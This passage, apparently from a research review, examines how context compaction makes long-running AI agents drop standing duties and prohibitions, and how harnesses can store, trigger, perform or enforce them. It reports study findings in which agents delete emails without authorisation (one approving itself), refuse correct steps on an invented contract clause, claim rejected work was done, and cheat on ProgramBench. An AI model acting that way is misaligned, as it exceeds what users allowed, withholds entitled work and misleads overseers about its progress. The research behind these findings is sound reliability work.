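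A summary can also keep only part of a duty. "Changes 1–22 logged" makes a continuing duty look finished, and "save checkpoints regularly" drops the interval. To save checkpoints on schedule, the agent needs to know both the full instruction and when it last saved. A prohibition is simpler to preserve, because "never touch the live database" means the same thing whatever the agent has done so far.

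### How much survives a summary

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built StageIF, created a test called CONPACT to measure how often summaries lose standing instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* studies "side constraints", which are lasting instructions about how to do a task rather than the goal of the task. These include duties and prohibitions as well as preferences and format rules.

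The researchers took 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens each from each of three settings: an agent using tools, an agent doing web research, and ordinary chat. They added one of 15 side constraints to the user's first message, compacted the history, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the compacted version still contained the constraint. A person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with all of them.

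On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. That average includes two methods that don't write a summary at all. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes less important words, and both lost nearly every instruction. These are the results for the methods that had a model write a summary:

| Summariser | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | General | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
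| Qwen3-30B | General | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | With a heading for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | With a heading for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The four rows with open models average 9% and the two with GPT-5.4-mini average 50%, so the 17% figure is a poor guide to any particular agent. GPT-5.4-mini's task was also harder in one respect, since its histories were 220,000 tokens long.

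The chat setting may exaggerate the loss. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so it was somewhat reasonable for a summary to treat an instruction from the first one as finished, even though the instruction began with "For the rest of this session". The research setting resembles the migration more closely, because a single user message starts a long stretch of independent work. Retention in that setting ranged from 1% to 98%, depending on the summariser and the prompt.

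Summaries were also more likely to keep instructions that appeared later in the history. With gpt-oss-120b and the constraints heading, the tool-use summaries kept 36% of instructions from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. This is bad for standing obligations, which people normally give before the work begins. Summaries of shorter histories kept more instructions, around 90% at 10,000 tokens in the tool-use setting. Calling an instruction important or repeating it helped somewhat, though the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

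Wang and colleagues also tested 126 human-written constraints from real software requests that coding agents had worked on. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Most of the 126 were probably prohibitions, since 89 came from paragraphs containing words such as "don't" or "never".

### What agents do when a prohibition is missing

Wang and colleagues tested whether a prohibition's absence from a summary changes what an agent does. They modelled the experiment on an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, had reported that an agent began deleting Yue's emails despite an instruction to confirm first.

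In the experiment, an agent built on gpt-oss-120b had to review 460 emails and suggest which to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The inbox exceeded the 100,000-token threshold for compaction, so the harness compacted the context partway through. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, without ever authorising a deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any session, but deleted at least one afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions.

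The rule was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30 sessions. The published totals imply that agents deleted email in 37% of the sessions where the summary dropped the rule and 8% of those where it kept it. The 100 sessions came from only 20 runs, each continued with five different phrases, so the effective samples are smaller than the session counts. The zero deletion rate before compaction therefore rests on 20 runs.

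Restating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summary and the inbox were the same in both conditions, so the missing rule accounts for much of the problem, but not all of it. In the example that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. After the rule was restated, one agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email, and another asked for confirmation in the same step as it called the delete tool.

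Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a cleaner version of this test with GLM-5.1. The agent had a company rule, such as not sending email outside the company, and later received a request to break it. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, but never when the rule was added back to the same summary. It also never broke the rule with the full history, although that was only about 5,900 tokens long.

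Chen's remedy, called pinning, stores such rules outside the part of the conversation that the harness compacts and reinserts them word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models tested. The tests covered only prohibitions, and each ended with a request that directly conflicted with the pinned rule, which gave the model a strong cue to apply it. No such request arrives when a checkpoint is due, so a pinned duty can still fail in the ways earlier sections described for instructions that remain in context.

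### Rules lost over many compactions

An eight-hour job may go through several compactions, and each new summary is based partly on the last one. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message prohibits copying the original program, accessing the internet, and deriving the new version from the original. The harness, OpenCode, didn't keep this message after compaction.

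On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed greatly:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

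Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to the fact that a summary can't restate a rule the previous summary lost. That must happen sometimes, but the averages probably overstate the effect. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.6 about 5 times. The figures for the tenth compaction and later therefore come mostly from the models that compacted often, which also dropped the most rules from the start.

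The loss also didn't explain why agents cheated, because in these runs they began breaking rules before the first compaction, when they still had all three. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even contribute to the loss, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to include it in its summary.

Task scores gave almost no sign that anything was missing after compaction. The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on ProgramBench and two other benchmarks, one on reproducing research papers and one on training small models. Earlier and more frequent compaction made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 and above. The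 tests covered only a few tasks from each benchmark, and the results for training small models were too variable to show much.

Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks compaction-friendly because the goal stays fixed and the agent's progress is saved on disk. The migration is compaction-friendly for the same reasons. A team that judged its harness by whether migrations succeed could conclude that compaction was harmless even if the agent stopped writing the log halfway through every run.

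Saving the full history to a file before compacting didn't improve task scores either, although in principle the agent could recover every lost instruction from it. The agent has to search the file, and an agent that doesn't know it has lost an instruction has little reason to do so.

### Results for duties

Most of the evidence on duties comes from checking what summaries contain. CONPACT's 15 instructions include three recurring duties, which Wang and colleagues classify as process constraints: search the web before answering, restate the question before answering it, and end each finished task with a one-line summary. The last resembles the migration's phase reports. On average across the three settings, summaries kept process constraints less often than the other four types, though in some settings constraints on actions were kept no more often.

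Salle and colleagues found a similar weakness in real use. They studied 44 sessions between people and Anthropic's coding agent in which the harness had compacted the context at least once. A model extracted 269 instructions that still applied just before compaction, and another check determined whether the next summary conveyed them. The summaries lost 19% of the instructions overall. Process instructions (35.9% lost) and limits on what the agent may change (36.8%) were about six times as likely to be lost as feature requirements, which specify what to build (6.2%).

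Process instructions in this study included pausing for review between phases and committing changes in a particular way, which can both be standing obligations. They also included "proceed autonomously" and choices of editing method, so the 35.9% loss rate covers more than standing obligations. It is unsurprising that losses were lower than in CONPACT, since over a third of the instructions were feature requirements and the sessions used Anthropic's models and harness instead of small open models.

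Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on the information needed to continue the task. That includes which feature to build next, but the work can continue without the instruction to pause for review. This explanation fits the results, though nobody has tested it directly. Feature requirements are also easier to recover after compaction, because the agent can often reconstruct them from its own half-finished code.

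Only a small amount of evidence links the loss of a duty to later behaviour. In one part of CONPACT, gpt-oss-120b could answer freely or call tools, and GPT-5.4 judged whether its next step followed the instruction. The test used six instructions. Two were duties, searching before answering and showing each action to the user before taking it, and the other four were prohibitions or preferences. The pooled results were:

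| What the model received | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| Full history without the instruction | 27.8% |
| Full history with the instruction at the start | 73.4% |
| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the instruction added at the end | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model did hardly better than if the user had never given the instruction. But the full history didn't make compliance reliable either, and the model scored 26 points higher with a short summary that had the instruction at the end. On a multiple-choice version of the test, two smaller models followed instructions more often after compaction than with the full history, even though most of the summaries had left the instructions out. Qwen3-30B, for example, rose from 45.7% to 59.8%. Compaction can therefore help an agent follow a standing instruction by removing old text, as long as the instruction stays in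 the context.

These tests check only the next step, so they can't show whether an agent would make its next 18 log entries after compaction. The results for prohibitions also probably understate the risk that agents will neglect duties, because an agent can comply with a prohibition by doing nothing but has to act to fulfil a duty. In the inbox experiment, agents left the emails alone in 63% of the sessions where the rule had been lost.

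A direct test would be to pause an agent just before its context is summarised, then continue copies of the run from three different summaries. The first would omit the standing instruction, the second would include it, and the third would also include when the agent last carried it out. Counting how often each copy carries out the instruction over the next ten times it is due would show how much performance drops when each piece of information is missing, and whether the agent can infer the instruction from the log and checkpoints it left on disk.

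### Keeping the original prompt

The harness can keep the user's original prompt word for word and compact only the work that followed. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents with compaction, keeps the task prompt and adds the summary and the latest step. *FOCUS* (2026) also leaves the original request untouched. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the company's coding agent reloads the system prompt and the project's main policy file after compaction. Chen's results support this approach. Compaction caused no additional violations when a rule was in a preserved system message, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rule was a standing instruction from the user.

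If the harness preserves the team's first message, duties given there are largely safe from being lost in summarisation. The instructions to log, save and report will still be in context in the eighth hour, and CONPACT's retention rates don't apply to them. The ProgramBench losses depended on a harness that discarded the first message, so a team would benefit from checking what its own harness keeps.

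Instructions that the user gives later can still be lost. Suppose that in the third hour the team asks for checkpoints every 15 minutes because the changes are getting riskier. Compaction then preserves the original message, which contains the 30-minute interval, but summarises the correction. If the summary omits the correction, the agent will return to the old schedule, and the preserved prompt will seem to confirm it. Salle and colleagues point out that users in interactive sessions add and change instructions as the work goes on, and that most of these are never written to a file.

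Rules in policy files can disappear too. In Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that applies only to certain folders enters the conversation when the agent opens a file in one of them, so compaction summarises it along with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must survive compaction into the main policy file.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option to keep recent messages, but this helps only if the instruction is recent. An instruction given in the third hour wouldn't be among them if the context window filled in the sixth. Developers can also write their own summary prompt. In CONPACT's chat setting, adding an explicit request to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B, though most instructions were still lost.

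A simpler solution is to keep all the user's messages. In CONPACT's tool-use histories, only 9 of about 120 turns came from the user, so this would often take little space, unless the user pasted in long documents. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, tested a compaction method that keeps every user message and everything the agent wrote to the user. They froze one coding session just before compaction and continued it 35 times with each of three methods. With their method, the agent stuck to its earlier plan about twice as often as with either alternative. But the agent came up with that plan itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the method preserves a user's standing instructions any better in practice.

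Wang and colleagues instead used a second, small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to extract the instructions. It checks each user message as it arrives for lasting instructions and adds a one-sentence version of each to a list, which the harness appends to the summary after compaction. The list contained 90.3% of the inserted instructions in chat, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. For process constraints, the average was 91.3%. On multiple-choice questions about what to do next, compliance rose from about 54% with the summaries alone to between 93% and 96% with the list added.

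This is much better than any of the open summarisers did, but the test favoured the extractor, because the inserted instructions were worded to apply for the rest of the session and the extractor was prompted to look for lasting instructions. Wang and colleagues report these results for the inserted instructions, not for the less tidy ones from real software requests. The retention score also doesn't fall when the extractor lists instructions that were never meant to last. In the migration, the list would need a way to replace "every 30 minutes" with "every 15 minutes", or the agent would end up with both.

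None of these ways of preserving the user's words records what the agent has already done or promised. The extractor reads only user messages, so it would miss the time of the last checkpoint and any clean-up duty the agent had created for itself, such as deleting a decrypted backup. The agent still has to get that information from the summary or from disk.

Summaries can also add rules that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, had two small open models work on invented office and coding tasks with a definite record of what the agent was allowed to do. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries contained a restriction that the record didn't support, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false permission. These are probably underestimates, because AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. One summary treated a withdrawn approval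 as still valid. In an unplanned analysis, replacing such false permissions with neutral text cut the runs with an unauthorised action from 24 to 7 out of 120. Chu didn't test duties, but a false note that reports need approval could stop an agent from sending them.

If the summary is readable, the team can check it for missing or invented instructions. They can't do this with OpenAI's server-side compaction, which returns an encrypted item. They could instead question a copy of the compacted agent, as described earlier, to find out whether any instructions are missing.

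## Ledgers, reminders and enforcement by the harness

A team that doesn't want to depend on the agent for a duty can move part of it into the harness. The harness can store the duty, notice when it is due, perform it, or check that the agent has performed it. Each of these repairs different failures:

| Part moved to the harness | Example from the migration | Failure it can repair | Failure it can't repair |
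|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Keep a list of duties outside the context window | Compaction drops the instruction | The agent has the list but doesn't check the clock |
| Noticing | Send "save a checkpoint now" at two and a half hours | The agent misses the moment | The agent reads the message and doesn't act, or acts wrongly |
| Performing | Run a backup script every half hour | The agent forgets, miscounts or is busy | The duty needs a judgement that a script can't make |
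| Checking | Refuse the next schema change until the last one is in the log | The agent skips an entry | The entry is there but is empty or untrue |

### Storing the duty

A record outside the conversation protects a duty from compaction, as pinning and extraction do. It can also remind the agent what each duty is waiting for. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured this second benefit on PM-Bench, the simulated week with 81 scored tasks. (They are not the group behind TriggerBench or OptionWorld.)

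Each morning, and whenever the story seemed to change a task, an extra call to the agent's model updated a list of all the tasks with their triggers and statuses. In one set-up, the harness showed the agent this list at every step. In another, a further call compared the list with the current scene, and the harness told the agent which tasks were due now. These are averages over four runs of Qwen3-235B:

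| Set-up | Hit rate | False alarms per run | Queries per run | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 56% | 8 | 28 | 0.67 |
| Ledger the agent writes itself | 60% | 4 | 21 | 0.71 |
| List shown at every step | 64% | 1 | 29 | 0.77 |
| "Due now" messages | 70% | 16 | 62 | 0.71 |

With the list in view, the agent missed 2.5 visible-cue tasks per run instead of 8.2, and it almost never acted too early. But it checked the clock and the other channels no more often than before, and it still missed about 12 tasks that depended on the time and all 15 that depended on another channel. A stored list therefore helps an agent that has forgotten a condition, but not one that doesn't check whether the condition holds.

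The "due now" messages more than doubled the number of times the agent checked the clock, partly because they flagged when timed tasks were pending and the agent had no clock reading. The hit rate also rose. But 28% of the messages were for tasks that weren't due, and the agent usually acted on those too.

### Working out what is due

Once a duty is in a structured record, ordinary code can do part of the noticing. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, built a Prospective Intention Store on this idea, with small language models (SLMs) in mind. Each deferred task is a record with three fields,

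I = (φ, α, σ),

where φ is the trigger, α is the action, and σ is the status: pending, done or cancelled. The set of actions due at a given step is then

D* = { α : (φ, α, σ) is in the store, σ = pending, and the current evidence satisfies φ }.

This is close to Liu and Gabriel's definition of "due", with the status made explicit. At every step the system goes through four operations:

1. **Form.** The model picks out any new commitments in the text and fills in their triggers and actions. Code assembles the records.
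2. **Revise.** The model checks whether the new text changes an existing record. It can propose a new trigger, a new action or a cancellation, and code applies the change.
3. **Filter.** Code removes records that are finished, belong to another day or wait for a different clock time. The rest form a short board of candidates. A task that depends on an unread channel stays on the board as something to check.
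4. **Decide.** The model chooses which channels to query, reads the replies and selects the tasks on the board that are due. Code marks them done.

Suppose the migration team asks for a message if the backup falls more than a minute behind. The record's trigger is a lag of over 60 seconds. Since nobody has measured the lag yet, Filter leaves the record on the board, and Decide gives the model a specific reason to query the backup. The model answers a series of narrow questions instead of searching the whole conversation for its obligations.

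Zhao and Wu compared the store with no store and with six memory systems that retrieve past information (their text counts seven). These are the results on the PM-Bench week:

| Model | F1, no store | F1, best retrieval memory | F1, intention store | False alarms, no store → intention store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 58.3% | 82.9% | 5 → 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 15 → 31 |
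| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 52.5% | 57.2% | 48 → 38 |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 6.6% | 66.2% | 11 → 12 |

With the store, DeepSeek missed none of the seven tasks it had been told about on an earlier day, down from four, and two of the nine tasks affected by an update, down from five. Gemma, a model small enough to run on a phone, went from a score near zero to a higher score than many larger models, though it still missed seven of the nine updated tasks.

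The paper says the store lets small models beat the published large-model result, but that result is the 65.1% average for Liu and Gabriel's optional heartbeat. Of the models using the store, only DeepSeek beats GPT-5.4's score with the optional heartbeat. Qwen3-8B did much better in its single run with the heartbeat (71.9%) than with the store. A simple periodic message may therefore help some models as much as the whole system does.

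Zhao and Wu leave ablations of individual operations to future work, so the gain could come from the records, the rules in Filter or just more frequent queries. They also don't report hit rates by type of trigger. With the store, a simulated week with DeepSeek took 16.4 minutes instead of 1.3 and used at least two and a half times as many tokens, not counting the calls that judged and revised the records.

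The three statuses are a problem for standing obligations because once the agent has saved the first checkpoint, the record is done, and nothing in the published design makes it pending again half an hour later. PM-Bench hardly tests this because most of its tasks, including the regular ones, appear in a new plan each morning. The problem looks easy to fix for obligations that recur at a fixed interval, since code could create the next record whenever it closes the last one. An obligation such as "log each schema change" would need a trigger that stays active throughout the job and code that matches each entry to its change.

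### Keeping a duty pending

Bei and colleagues' PRO-MEMORY system handles repetition by labeling each intention ONCE or RECURRING. Each record holds an objective, an optional condition and links to supporting messages, but no fixed action. The system chooses the action only when it is time to act, because the right one may depend on what has happened since the record was made.

PRO-MEMORY follows the four phases of prospective remembering that psychologists distinguish. In formation, the model creates an intention and has to cite the message it came from. In maintenance, the intention stays pending whether or not anyone mentions it again. If the user reschedules, the system links the new message to the old record instead of overwriting it. In initiation, the model compares the linked messages with the current situation and gives one of five verdicts: act, wait, look something up, already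 satisfied or no longer wanted. In enactment, the system combines the resulting action with whatever the agent was already about to do. It retires a one-off intention only after the harness has recorded that the agent issued the action.

One case from PM-Bench shows the benefit of separating a reminder from a decision to act. The agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time, but the call was later cancelled. Two retrieval systems brought up the call whenever something related appeared and proposed making it before the set time. One proposed it again after the cancellation. PRO-MEMORY kept the call pending, removed it when the cancellation arrived and did nothing at the original time.

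Across five models, average F1 on PM-Bench rose from 47.9% with no memory to 73.2% with PRO-MEMORY. Claude Sonnet 4.5's hit rate rose from 43% to 70%, and its false alarms fell from 18 to 8. However, a rival system called RWM averaged 69.5% and did better than PRO-MEMORY on GLM-4.7. RWM uses a second model to watch the work and decide when to pass on a reminder. In the main results for the two Claude models, PRO-MEMORY also received feedback from the evaluator after each simulated day, while its rivals did not. In repeated runs without that feedback, it led the best rival by an average of 1.9 points. Most of the improvement over no memory therefore seems available to any system that decides in a separate step whether to bring up a stored item.

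The ablations support this reading. When the system discarded every pending intention each time a new event arrived, F1 fell by only about two points. The small drop makes sense because the agent still had the conversation in its context window and PM-Bench lists the open tasks in a menu. Removing the links to the original messages did more harm, at least for Claude Haiku 4.5, where F1 fell by 8.5 points and false alarms more than doubled. Storing intentions would matter more in a migration that goes through several compactions and has no menu.

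The two papers report opposite effects for ordinary retrieval memory. Bei and colleagues found that every retrieval system raised the PM-Bench scores of all five models they tested, but in Zhao and Wu's runs all six retrieval systems lowered DeepSeek's score. Both teams used a single week of 81 tasks, so different outcomes on a few tasks could explain some of the difference.

PRO-MEMORY's RECURRING label keeps an intention pending after each checkpoint is saved, but the record has no field for when the agent last acted. The model has to work out from the linked messages whether the ninth checkpoint is due or already saved, and people make repetition errors when they face the same question. Recording the time of the last save would remove the ambiguity. Bei and colleagues don't report results for recurring intentions separately.

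### When the agent gets a correct instruction and still doesn't act

Zhang and colleagues also designed a test that shows what can go wrong after the harness has detected a duty. An agent manages a procurement project over 44 turns. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one midway and sometimes mentions a finished step again as if it were new. The agent should carry out each step once, when its prerequisites are complete, and record it with the right code and work-order number. Programs check the records exactly.

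The researchers varied only how the state of the project reached the agent. These are the shares of conversations with no errors, for projects with 15 steps:

| What the harness does | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies only the conversation | 50% | 63% | 32% |
| Shows an accurate checklist | 59% | 88% | 36% |
| Tells the agent what to do about each request | 87% | 95% | 75% |
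| Also refuses actions that break the rules | 98% | 93% | 97% |

An accurate checklist helped little without reasoning. At turn 20 of one conversation, the user mentioned a finished step again, and the agent replied that the checklist marked it as done, then did it anyway. Direct instructions that named a step and said what to do with it worked much better, but moving them from the user's message to the system prompt cut Qwen3-235B's success from 87% to 48%. Mittal's and StageIF's reminders had small effects even near the end of the prompt, but they restated a general rule instead of naming a specific step.

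The last row of the table describes a gate, software that stands between the agent and its tools and refuses certain actions. A gate can stop a wrong action but can't make the agent take a right one. In 1,280 conversations with Qwen3-235B behind the gate, the agent missed 68 steps that it should have carried out:

- In 17 cases the harness had correctly told the agent to carry out the step now, and the agent declined. Twelve of these refusals came from the reasoning version, which gave invented grounds. Nine times it cited a clause terminating the project, and no such clause existed.
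- In 16 cases the agent received the same correct instruction and tried to comply, but recorded the wrong code or work-order number.
- In 35 cases the harness was wrong. It had misread the plan and told the agent that the step was blocked. In 21 of them the agent made the correct entry anyway, and the gate refused it.

So 33 of the 68 omissions followed a correct instruction. They were rare, at well under 1% of the steps due, and a harness could catch many of them by checking for a valid record and prompting the agent again if there was none. The conditions were also easy, because the user had just requested the step, whereas an agent would be in the middle of something else when a checkpoint falls due.

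A gate can still help with some standing obligations if the team restates the duty as a prohibition. For example, a duty to log every schema change can become a rule that the harness refuses change 13 until change 12 is in the log. Similarly, the harness can refuse further changes once the newest checkpoint is more than 30 minutes old. The drawback is that an agent that doesn't comply gets stuck, and an agent trying to finish the task has an incentive to write the shortest entry the gate will accept.

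Rejecting an agent's action can also produce false records. When the gate rejected an action by Qwen3.6-35B and the agent learned of it only on the next turn, 70 of its 86 replies read as if the work had been done. When the harness reported the rejection immediately and let the agent rewrite its reply, none of the 89 replies read that way.

### When the harness has the wrong rule

A harness can enforce a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. In the procurement test, a model call matched each request to a step in the plan. It was always right with the researchers' standard wording and right about 98% of the time when another model rephrased the requests. But with the rephrased requests, the share of flawless conversations fell from 92% to 58% with instructions alone and from 100% to 78% with the gate. Each conversation had 19 such requests, so an error rate of just over 2% would affect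 about a third of conversations. Agents without the matching step had no such decline, because they read the rephrased requests themselves and understood them correctly.

The researchers also deliberately corrupted the harness's records. In 12 conversations, the only error was an unfinished step marked as done, and all 12 failed because the agent followed the harness's instruction not to repeat the step. Similarly, if the store in the migration wrongly marked the ninth checkpoint as saved, the agent would skip it, whereas an agent working without the harness might have saved it.

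Gates do the most harm when deciding whether a task is due requires interpretation. On PM-Bench, Zhang and colleagues tried a gate that refused any task the matching call hadn't recognised as due. With Qwen3.6-35B, that call recognised only 37% of the due tasks. The gate refused about 22 of the agent's choices per run, and about 17 of those choices were correct. F1 was 0.55 with the gate, 0.63 with no help, and 0.72 when the agent was shown the list without any enforcement.

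A model can produce different rules each time it translates the same written policy into code. The researchers compiled an airline's policy into a gate for τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark used in the stage-tag experiments. The version they used raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54% and blocked none of the 49 correct actions in the reference solutions. A fresh compilation of the same document, which lacked a correction they had made after testing the first, would have blocked 10 of the 49. Most of these wrongly blocked actions resulted from a stricter reading of the rules for cheap tickets. A team can find such errors by testing a new rule on past correct work before letting it block anything.

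The gates used no more tokens than the plain conversation, even with the matching calls included, because agents answered direct instructions briefly and this kept the conversation short. The checklist used 34% to 58% more because each copy stayed in the history. False alarms are harder to avoid than extra token use. On ProactiveBench, a second test in which Bei and colleagues' system had to offer help unasked, the judging model rejected 32% to 44% of the offers.

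### Hooks, progress files and scheduled runs

Current coding agents let teams move duties into the harness with hooks. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains that each hook responds to an event, such as the start of a session, a tool call about to run, a successful tool call, or the agent being about to finish. In one of the guide's examples, a hook appends every successful shell command to a file, so the activity log doesn't depend on the agent remembering to update it.

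The log's accuracy depends partly on which event triggers the hook. A hook that runs before each command also records commands that another hook then blocks. In the guide's example, the log includes a deletion that never happened. A hook that runs only after a command succeeds leaves out failed commands, even if they changed something. If a migration script altered two tables and crashed on the third, this hook would record nothing, so the team would need a second hook for failed calls.

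Hooks can miss events too. A hook triggered by the agent's editing tools doesn't run when the agent changes a file through a shell command, so for a complete audit Anthropic suggests scanning the project's files once per turn. If a hook's script crashes, the agent's action goes ahead in most cases unless the team has set the hook to block on failure, so a full disk could end the log without stopping the migration. According to Anthropic's reference page, hooks defined in a user's local settings don't normally carry over to cloud sessions, so a team that moves a job to the cloud can accidentally lose its log.

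Some hooks only store or check a duty. After compaction, a hook can put chosen text back into the context. The guide's example restores a reminder to run the tests before committing, and the guide suggests replacing the fixed text with a command that lists recent commits. That command could also print a progress file of what the agent has finished and what comes next. If the output included the last lines of the log, the agent would get back both the duty and the time it was last performed, which few summaries preserve. However, the file helps only if the agent keeps it accurate and current, which is another standing obligation.

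When a check needs judgement, a hook can have a model decide whether the action may proceed. Part of the duty then depends on a model again. This model has an advantage over the agent because it is called at the right moment and has only one question to answer, but it can still be wrong.

With scheduled runs, the harness keeps track of when a task is due. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes one-time reminders and a command that repeats a prompt at a set interval within a session, for example to check on a long build. An agent told to save a checkpoint every half hour would no longer have to track the time, but it would still have to save the checkpoint. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* describes routines that start on the company's servers at a set time, after an event or when another program requests it. The schedules it lists are hourly, nightly and weekly,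 so routines suit separate jobs better than a recurring duty within one job. Anthropic warns that a task scheduled on the user's own machine starts only while the app is open and the computer is awake, which could leave a gap in an overnight migration.

### What the harness should do itself

There is a strong argument for giving the harness any duty that a team can express as code. Code writes the fortieth log entry the same way as the first, regardless of compaction or a difficult problem in the primary task. Even a model with a 98% hit rate would complete all 61 duties in only about 29% of migrations. If the harness handled the 40 log entries and 16 checkpoints without error, the model would have only the 5 reports left to do and a 90% chance of a flawless run.

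The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of automation, because the reports are probably the hardest of the duties. If the agent sent each report 80% of the time, it would send all five in only about a third of runs. The argument also holds only if code can detect the trigger and the record it produces serves the team's purpose.

The log mostly meets both conditions. Schema changes are best recorded in the database itself, since many databases can log every change to their structure, whatever program made it. That avoids the gaps in hooks and shows what each change did, where a shell log might show only that the agent ran a file called "migrate". An automatic entry still doesn't show why the agent chose a particular column type, or that the change can't be reversed because it discarded data. The team could have the database log the changes and require the agent to add a sentence of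 explanation before the next one, though software can check only that the sentence exists, not that it is right.

Checkpoints are even easier to automate. A scheduler can copy the database every half hour, and a second script can restore each copy somewhere safe and run a few queries to check that it works. An agent would rarely do either job better. The timing needs some care, because a copy made partway through a set of connected changes may restore without errors and still leave the database in a state that no application can use. The agent could signal when it has finished such a set, and the scheduler could wait a few minutes for the signal and copy anyway if none arrives.

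Someone still has to decide when to restore the copies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a model to annotate each run. Restoring the agents' own earlier state would have been enough to recover in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A database checkpoint has the same limit. If the plan for phase 4 is wrong, going back to the end of phase 3 helps only after someone has used the log and the reports to find the mistake.

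The same analysis suggests that checks have to lead to a specific action, so a rule for what happens when the log has a gap is much more useful than a warning about the gap. In 72% of the failed runs, evidence against the error was present before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

Reports can be automated only in part. If the team supplies a list assigning the 40 changes to their phases, code can detect when a phase has ended, prompt the agent, and refuse to start the next phase until a report exists. It can also fill in the number of changes, the time they took and any errors, but it can't decide what the team needs to hear. Suppose a change in phase 3 ran without an error but left 2% of customers without an address. An automatic report would list the change as successful. The agent might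 have noticed the missing addresses, and whether they matter depends on what the company uses them for. Anthropic's documentation includes an example of this division of work, in which the harness starts a scheduled task that tests a new build, scans the error logs and posts the model's decision on whether to release the build.

A harness that must always produce a report can be worse than one that sometimes produces none. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one such system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. This count comes from a text search of the transcripts, so it doesn't depend on the model's annotations. A team reading such an answer has no reason to suspect a problem. If the migration agent fails to write its third report, the harness should send a notice that the report is missing.

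## Whether training closes the gap

No published study appears to have trained agents on recurring duties and then tested them on long jobs. The nearest work rewards agents for following other kinds of instructions and procedures. There is real but uneven evidence that newer models keep duties better. Scores on HANDBOOK.md rose quickly during 2026, yet GPT-6 Astra reported its stage less accurately than GPT-4.1 after finishing a task. Successive models also differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what caused a gain. More reasoning at run time helped GPT-5.2 give more warnings when it also had a request to answer, but barely changed the mid-task reports in StageIF.

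### The incentive argument

There is a plausible argument that ordinary training gives agents no reason to keep a log:

1. Developers train agents largely on whether the task succeeded.
2. A skipped log entry rarely changes whether the task succeeds.
3. Training therefore gives the agent little reason to keep the log.
4. Where training also penalises extra time, it gives the agent a reason to drop the log.

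A simple reward formula makes the steps easier to check:

R = S − cT + wK

An agent's reward can be written as 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, plus w for each duty performed, minus c for each turn. A log entry that takes one turn and doesn't affect success changes the reward by w − c. If training scores only the outcome, w and c are both zero and the entry makes no difference. If training also penalises turns but doesn't reward duties, the entry lowers the reward by c.

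The first premise holds for the published recipes, at least in the stages that train agents. These stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task several times and training makes the actions in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after its initial training on text, has separate stages for general tool use and coding. In the tool-use stage, a program checks the database when the run ends and awards 1 or 0. The coding stage bases the score on whether the final state passes the tests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also scores coding agents on whether their code compiles and passes its tests. Both recipes are for open models, so they don't show how OpenAI or Anthropic train theirs.

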